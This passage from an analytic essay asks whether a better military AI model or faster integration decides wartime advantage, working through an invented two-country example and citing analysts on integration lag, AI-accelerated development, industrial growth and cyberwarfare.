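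To see when each view is right, suppose country A has the better model but country B has put its model into more of its headquarters. Each country's overall gain is the gain in a headquarters that has the model multiplied by the share of headquarters that have it.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in each equipped headquarters | 40% | 30% |
| Share equipped on the first day | 20% | 60% |
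| Overall gain on the first day | 8% | 18% |
| Share equipped after a year of war | 90% | 90% |
| Overall gain after a year of war | 36% | 27% |

A latent advantage is useful only if the war and the advantage both last longer than it takes to put the advantage to use. If the shares grow steadily, A overtakes B after a little more than six months. In a five-week war, A never catches up, despite its better model. In a four-year war, A is ahead most of the time, as long as it keeps the better model. If B gets an equally good one after six months, A never moves ahead.

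The example supports preparation when a war is short or when the technology needs factories or trained crews. The latent-advantage view is stronger for software in a long war. Its defenders also have a good reply to Steckler: some preparation is impossible in peacetime. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that armed forces never really know what will work until they fight. But he said that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first, which is closer to Steckler's view.

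A race remains a danger under either view. If preparation matters most, governments have less reason to rush to develop the most advanced models, but more reason to field poorly tested tools. Scharre calls the rivalry between the United States and China an adoption competition rather than an arms race, and notes that AI accounted for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

The latent-advantage view has its own danger, because a country that expects its rival's lead to grow may act before that happens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen such shifts in power as a cause of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a country falling behind might resort to sabotage or even missile strikes. Slow integration would reduce this danger only if the lagging country's leaders believed integration would stay slow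 once a war began. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, true or not.

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist, thinks such fears exaggerate what a lead could do, even in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), he argues that a capable enemy would attack or counter any system that gave the other side a large advantage. The side with AGI would have to keep replacing its drones and other equipment, so the rate of resupply would limit its gains. He concludes that governments have fairly weak reasons to hurry. His argument is strongest for battles between large modern forces, where both sides already have a lot of firepower.

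### Would very capable AI shorten the lag itself?

Very capable AI could do much of the design, coding and planning that make up part of the lag. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that AGI could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to weeks, but he expects laboratories, test ranges, factories and combat data to become the new limits. For example, an AI system might design a better missile in an afternoon, but someone would still have to make the material, fire the missile and see whether it hits.

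In the earlier invented example of a 3.3-year wartime lag, development took one year, and production and training took two. If AI made development ten times faster and halved the time for paperwork and testing, the lag would still be 2.25 years. If AI also halved production and training time, the lag would be 1.25 years.

The Pentagon already uses AI to write software, and human review is becoming a larger part of the delay. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 calls AI-assisted development "a significant force multiplier". But *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that AI-written code must go through the same review and security tests as any other code, and that a person must approve changes to anything critical for safety or security. In a war, officials could relax these rules quickly, though more faults would get through.

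AI may soon be much better at this kind of work, so it would be a mistake to plan on it staying roughly as capable as it is now. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They cite an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off.

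Better AI does not guarantee quick adoption, though, and the evidence from the armed forces is mixed. Paul Damchik, a senior Army intelligence adviser, said in November 2026 that AI had proved effective at recognising targets, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) also quotes an Air Force official who sees AI as an aid to people rather than a replacement. Both were describing current tools, so their comments may be a poor guide to those of 2028.

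*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar dispute about the civilian economy. People who expect AGI to spread quickly argue that earlier technologies are a poor guide because none of them could help with its own adoption. Sceptics reply that approval, liability and changes to organisations would take time however capable the AI was. A war would weaken the sceptics' arguments about approval and liability more than the one about organisations. An AI system could write a new training manual in minutes, but soldiers would still have to practise together and learn when to trust their equipment.

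Even with far better AI, factory output would grow slowly by the standards of a short war. *The industrial explosion* estimates that human workers directed by AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories could then double in number about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate a similar doubling time for a fully automated economy. At that rate, output would grow by about 7 per cent in five weeks and 41 per cent in six months, and would be sixteen times as high after four years. American fighter production grew faster than this in the Second World War because the government could take workers and factories from other industries. A government with an automated economy could do the same, so weapons production might grow much faster than the economy as a whole.

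AI could also remove some tasks instead of speeding them up. If small drones could find and attack targets reliably on their own, an army would not have to wait three months for each new pilot. It would still need people to maintain the drones, plan their missions and keep them from attacking friendly troops. In October 2025, Scharre expected the broader shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades, but AI has since improved faster than most people expected.

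Cyberattacks have the fewest physical delays, and Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare. Binder writes that the US government temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. A country could use such a model in the first week of a war without building any weapons. Weisiger agrees that AGI is most likely to outperform people in cyberwarfare, but points out that it has no reliable way into systems cut off from outside networks.

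If AI speeds up its own integration, the slow-integration argument is weaker even in peacetime. A country with better AI might design, test and plan faster, so its lead in models would also give it a lead in fielding. The slow-integration argument assumes that a country's lead in AI is separate from the speed of its armed forces, so that a slow force can waste a good lead. A rival only a few months behind would get nearly as much help from its own AI, so the extra gain from a short lead might be small. The gain would be larger if the leader's AI also sped up AI research enough to widen the gap.
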